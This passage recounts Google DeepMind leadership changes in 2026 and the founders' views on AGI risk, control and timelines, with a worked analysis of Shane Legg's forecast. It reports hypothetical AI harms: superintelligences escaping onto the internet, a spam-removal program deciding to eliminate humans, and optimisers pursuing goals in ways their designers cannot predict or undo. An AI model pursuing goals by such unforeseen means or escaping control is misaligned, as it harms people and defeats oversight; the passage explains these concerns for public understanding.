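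The lead did not last. By the summer of 2026, the next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting protein structures, had left for Anthropic. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) also reports that employees pushed back strongly and that company sources blamed the delay partly on low morale.

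On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In a note to staff he wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time for "the big picture". Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) describes the move as formalising a shift away from daily management that had already begun. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%. Seven months earlier, Fortune had put Hassabis on its cover and portrayed him as more a scientist-philosopher than a corporate executive (*The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, 2026).

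Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, who co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president and did not inherit the title of chief executive. He wrote in a memo that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, and that the company had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Hassabis still has a say in AGI strategy as chairman, but the announcement did not give him a veto over what Google does with the technology.

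## What the founders said about general AI and its dangers

When DeepMind's founders bargained with Google over AGI, the idea that it might threaten humanity was still fringe, even among AI researchers. Within a year of the sale, two very famous men, one of them a DeepMind investor, had publicly endorsed the idea. Interviewers and audiences began asking the founders whether they agreed.

### The warnings of 2014

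In November 2014 Elon Musk posted a comment on Edge, the website that published the founders' joint statement the following year. He wrote that AI was advancing incredibly fast, and that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" knew how fast. He expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. He said the leading companies recognised the danger and believed they could keep bad superintelligences from escaping onto the internet, but that this remained to be seen. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reproduces the comment and reports that it disappeared within minutes. *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* (Benson, 2014) assumed that Musk had made it public by accident.

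As an investor, Musk may have seen work that DeepMind had not published. That made his warning worth hearing, but it also meant that readers couldn't check his main evidence. He had described the danger more clearly at a Vanity Fair conference, where he suggested that a program told to get rid of spam email might determine that the best way to do it was to get rid of humans. The program in this example pursues the goal people gave it, without malice, by a method they never considered.

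Stephen Hawking warned on 2 December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was responding to a BBC question about the new software he used to communicate. He feared that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quotes Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades but believed people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time".

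Musk and Hawking both described an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Neither gave a probability.

### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, then published a much calmer open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter called for more research on making AI reliable and useful to society, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document suggested topics in economics, law, philosophy, computer security and other fields.

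*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), dates the letter to 11 January and reports more than 70 initial signatories. They included Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and their DeepMind colleague Laurent Orseau. The institute's longer list adds Dominik Grewe, Trevor Back and Tom Schaul, also of DeepMind. Musk and Hawking signed too. AI Magazine printed the letter that December as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with the three founders among the listed authors.

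The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and it contains no call to slow down, so people who disagreed deeply about the danger could sign it. Both Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that AGI might well destroy humanity, did. The founders' signatures show that they supported safety research, but not how worried they were.

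### Where each founder stood

Hassabis took a middle position in a 2015 BBC interview with Ahmed, *Google's Demis Hassabis*. He said that AI could do harm if people used it irresponsibly, and that the concerns were valid. He wanted the debate to happen "decades before" the technology was powerful enough to worry about, so that the answers would be ready in time. He called the Terminator films "extremely unrealistic" and worried more about "something you might have missed". He thought it was much too early for regulation because nobody yet knew what to regulate. Researchers first needed to learn how to build the goal systems of such machines and what values to give them, which he expected to take about a decade.

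In his London lecture that November, Hassabis said human-level AI was "many decades away". When an audience member raised Hawking's fears, Hassabis replied that the two had had a long chat and that he thought Hawking "was quite reassured" to hear about DeepMind's approach. Bell records only Hassabis's account of that conversation.

Suleyman was more dismissive. Business Insider's *Google* reports that he called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" at Bloomberg's AI2015 conference in London in June 2015. He said AI would be a hugely powerful tool, but that people would direct it and limit its capabilities, as they do with washing machines and tractors. He also spent several minutes on slides about impending natural disasters, which he considered more urgent.

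Legg had sounded far more worried four years earlier, in June 2011, when he answered written questions from a blogger who was surveying experts on the risks of AI. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the definitions. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he doubted that anyone had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently.

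Legg didn't want to postpone AGI until someone had proved it safe. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers could hardly make a system safe before they knew how it would work. He thought some theory was useful, but expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. He was still taking part in the debate in December 2015, when he joined LeCun, Andrew Ng and others at a symposium described in the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015).

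Legg and Suleyman may differ partly because they were addressing different audiences. Legg was writing for people already interested in AI risk, before DeepMind had a famous product or a corporate owner. Suleyman was speaking for a Google subsidiary at a business conference. But tone can't easily explain the whole difference, because it's hard to regard the same risk as both the century's greatest and a distraction.

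### Would people stay in control?

Suleyman's comparison of AI to washing machines and tractors suits some AI systems. DQN could only choose joystick moves, and anyone could turn it off. The comparison is weaker for a system that chooses its own means to a goal. Unlike a tractor, which a driver steers, the program in Musk's example decides for itself how to get rid of spam.

Dafoe and Russell (2016) built their case on this difference in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and the first signatory of the open letter. They argued that the risk comes from using an optimiser that is more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because those people can't predict everything it will do and may be unable to undo the results. The risk, they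 said, does not depend on a machine spontaneously turning malevolent. They noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated this problem in 1960 and that nobody had solved it.

Hassabis's answers to the BBC are closer to this view than to Suleyman's. He worried about unforeseen consequences, "something you might have missed", and regarded machine goals and values as open research questions, which a tool like a washing machine doesn't raise.

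Legg's interview contains a better argument for expecting some human control. Hawking imagined an AI that takes off by redesigning itself. Legg thought the human team that built the first human-level system would more likely make it significantly superhuman, because they would understand how it worked. The machine would probably start improving itself only after that. Further progress could then be very fast, or it could be impossible because even the best algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. If he was right, people would have time to study a powerful system while they still controlled its development, though they might not use that time well.

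Suleyman's argument also depends on builders wanting to limit what they build. By January 2023 Hassabis had doubts about some of them. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told Time in *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). He believed AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and compared some of its developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. The article gives the example of a drug-design program that its developers found they could easily repurpose to design deadly chemicals.

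That May, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement went much further than the 2015 letter because it named extinction, but it gave no probability, so someone who thought the chance was only 1% could reasonably have signed. In 2025 Hassabis told CNN's Eadicicco and Stewart that he was less worried about job losses than about bad actors misusing AGI and about autonomous systems lacking the guardrails to keep them under control.

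### Did the alarm mislead the public?

Press coverage gave some support to Suleyman's view. Business Insider ran Musk's comment under a headline about killer robots arriving within five years, but Musk hadn't mentioned robots in it and had allowed for ten years. Hassabis and his co-founders also complained in their joint statement about "doomsday images" in the media. A reader who knew the subject only from such coverage could easily have thought the danger was a robot uprising.

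However, Dafoe and Russell objected to the same distortion while insisting that the risk was real. Bad headlines are a reason to explain the risk better. To show that concern about extinction was a distraction, Suleyman needed evidence that it was taking attention away from other problems, and the reports of his talk include none. The open letter, which he had signed five months earlier, covered long-term safety together with law and economics. He also had a chance to discuss one of the nearer issues he wanted people to focus on when someone at the talk asked about DeepMind's ethics board, but he would say only, "We will make it public in due course".

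Suleyman kept to his view for years. In September 2023 he called the existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction" and said there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss (Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). He was promoting *The Coming Wave*, his book about the dangers of AI and biotechnology, so he wasn't claiming that AI was safe. In another interview he gave a more practical reason, which was that people in policy circles who heard about superintelligence taking over had concluded that the whole subject was speculative and not for them. Suleyman had worked in government, and this is useful testimony about how some officials reacted, though it doesn't show whether the speculation was correct.

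In 2011 Legg thought the study of AGI risk would remain fringe until people took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes, so some public concern was necessary. But he called awareness a possible "double edged sword", because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, which could lead to an arms race. Events have partly supported him. DeepMind and its rivals have competed hard to build the technology whose risks they warn about, though commercial ambition could explain much of that competition without any panic.

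### Legg's forecast, worked through

Legg, unusually, gave his forecast as a probability distribution. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was keeping his prediction for human-level AI, a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. He assumed that nothing "crazy", such as a nuclear war, would happen first.

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. This is a natural choice for a waiting time, since it can't be negative and has a long tail of late dates. The mode is the most likely single value. The mean is later because the tail pulls it up. Two numbers, μ and σ, fix the whole curve:

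mode = exp(μ − σ²)

median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Legg didn't say when the waiting time starts. Suppose it starts on the day he posted, and that each year he named means the end of that year. The mode is then 14 years away and the mean 17. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

17/14 = exp(1.5σ²)

The logarithm of 17/14 is 0.194, so σ² is 0.129 and σ is 0.36. The formula for the mean gives μ = ln 17 − 0.065 = 2.768. The median is exp(2.768), or 15.9 years, which falls at the end of 2027. A 90% chance corresponds to 1.282σ above μ on the bell curve, which gives exp(2.768 + 0.461), or 25.3 years, in early 2037.

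The choice of starting date hardly matters. Al Fin's 2009 blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* shows that Legg had already published the forecast two years earlier. Using the end of 2009 as the starting date leaves the median at the end of 2027 and moves the 90% date by about five months.

Legg's other answers complicate matters more. In his June 2011 interview, he gave the years by which he thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, again assuming no global catastrophe.

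| Chance of human-level AI | Year implied by the mode and mean | Year given in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2018 |
| 50% | 2027 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2037 | 2050 |

The middle dates agree, but the forecast in the interview puts much more probability on a long wait. Al Fin records another range, a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036, whereas the log-normal curve gives roughly 2020 to 2040. Legg evidently had a stable idea of the middle date but was much vaguer about the earliest and latest dates. The 2037 date follows from the two numbers he posted, but he might not have endorsed it.

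He also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple problems, including new ones. Separate programs had most of these abilities by then, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022, about three years late. This single network could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm, but it didn't process sound.

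### How far away was AGI?

In a joint statement in 2015, Hassabis and his co-founders denied that human-level AI was "just around the corner" and wrote that the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers". They thought this would give the field time to deal with questions of safety and ethics.

General AI being far off was never much of a reason not to prepare for it. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Russell arguing that because AI is likely to succeed, and unconstrained success brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, people should ask what they can do now to improve the odds. Russell compared controlling AI to containing a nuclear fusion reaction, which fusion researchers treat as one of the main problems of their field. Hassabis plainly agreed about preparing, since he wanted the debate to start decades early. His view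 that regulation could wait depended more on general AI being far off.

Hassabis has since changed his estimate. In August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive, he told staff in a note that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Nolan, who reports the note, gives no date for AGI and no reasons for Hassabis's confidence. If Hassabis is right, his 2015 estimate of "many decades" was far too long, since he wrote the note less than eleven years later.

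Hassabis had been more cautious earlier in 2026. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind and said current systems weren't close. They lacked consistency, since a model that solved Olympiad problems could still fail at elementary mathematics if someone rephrased the question. They also lacked true creativity, by which he meant the ability to pose an important new question as well as answer one. As a test, he proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another test was whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go.

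One of his complaints, that language models couldn't learn a new game, was soon out of date. By September, GPT-6 Astra was solving the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That doesn't show whether a model could discover relativity or invent Go, but it is relevant to a milestone from Legg's 2011 interview. Asked what would put human-level AI within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. "I think we'll be getting close," he wrote. The ARC puzzles are simpler to perceive than most video games, but GPT-6 Astra fits this description much better than DQN did. If it meets the milestone, Legg's rule implies human-level AI by about 2031.

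Legg's forecast has barely changed. JD Supra's *Shane Legg's Vision* reports that in a 2023 interview he reaffirmed a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he later gave the same odds for "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Hassabis's definition of AGI matches the full version, so when the two men say "AGI", they may mean systems that Legg expects to arrive several years apart.

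Legg's 2011 curve gives a 43% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, the curve's median for the remaining cases becomes mid-2031. The forecast therefore can't be proved wrong for some time, but in late 2026 it looks much better than the forecast of "many decades".

Musk's ten years ended in November 2024 without the kind of disaster his comment suggested. It's hard to call him wrong, because he predicted a risk and never defined "seriously dangerous". A program that can design deadly chemicals might qualify. His later forecasts are easier to check. The technology site TechBullion reports that he predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

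Suleyman's expectations have changed the most. In October 2016 he thought AI was still decades away from replacing people at work on a large scale, according to Fortune (2016). In February 2026, as chief executive of Microsoft AI, he predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, TechBullion reports. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because a system can match people at a task without employers replacing them.
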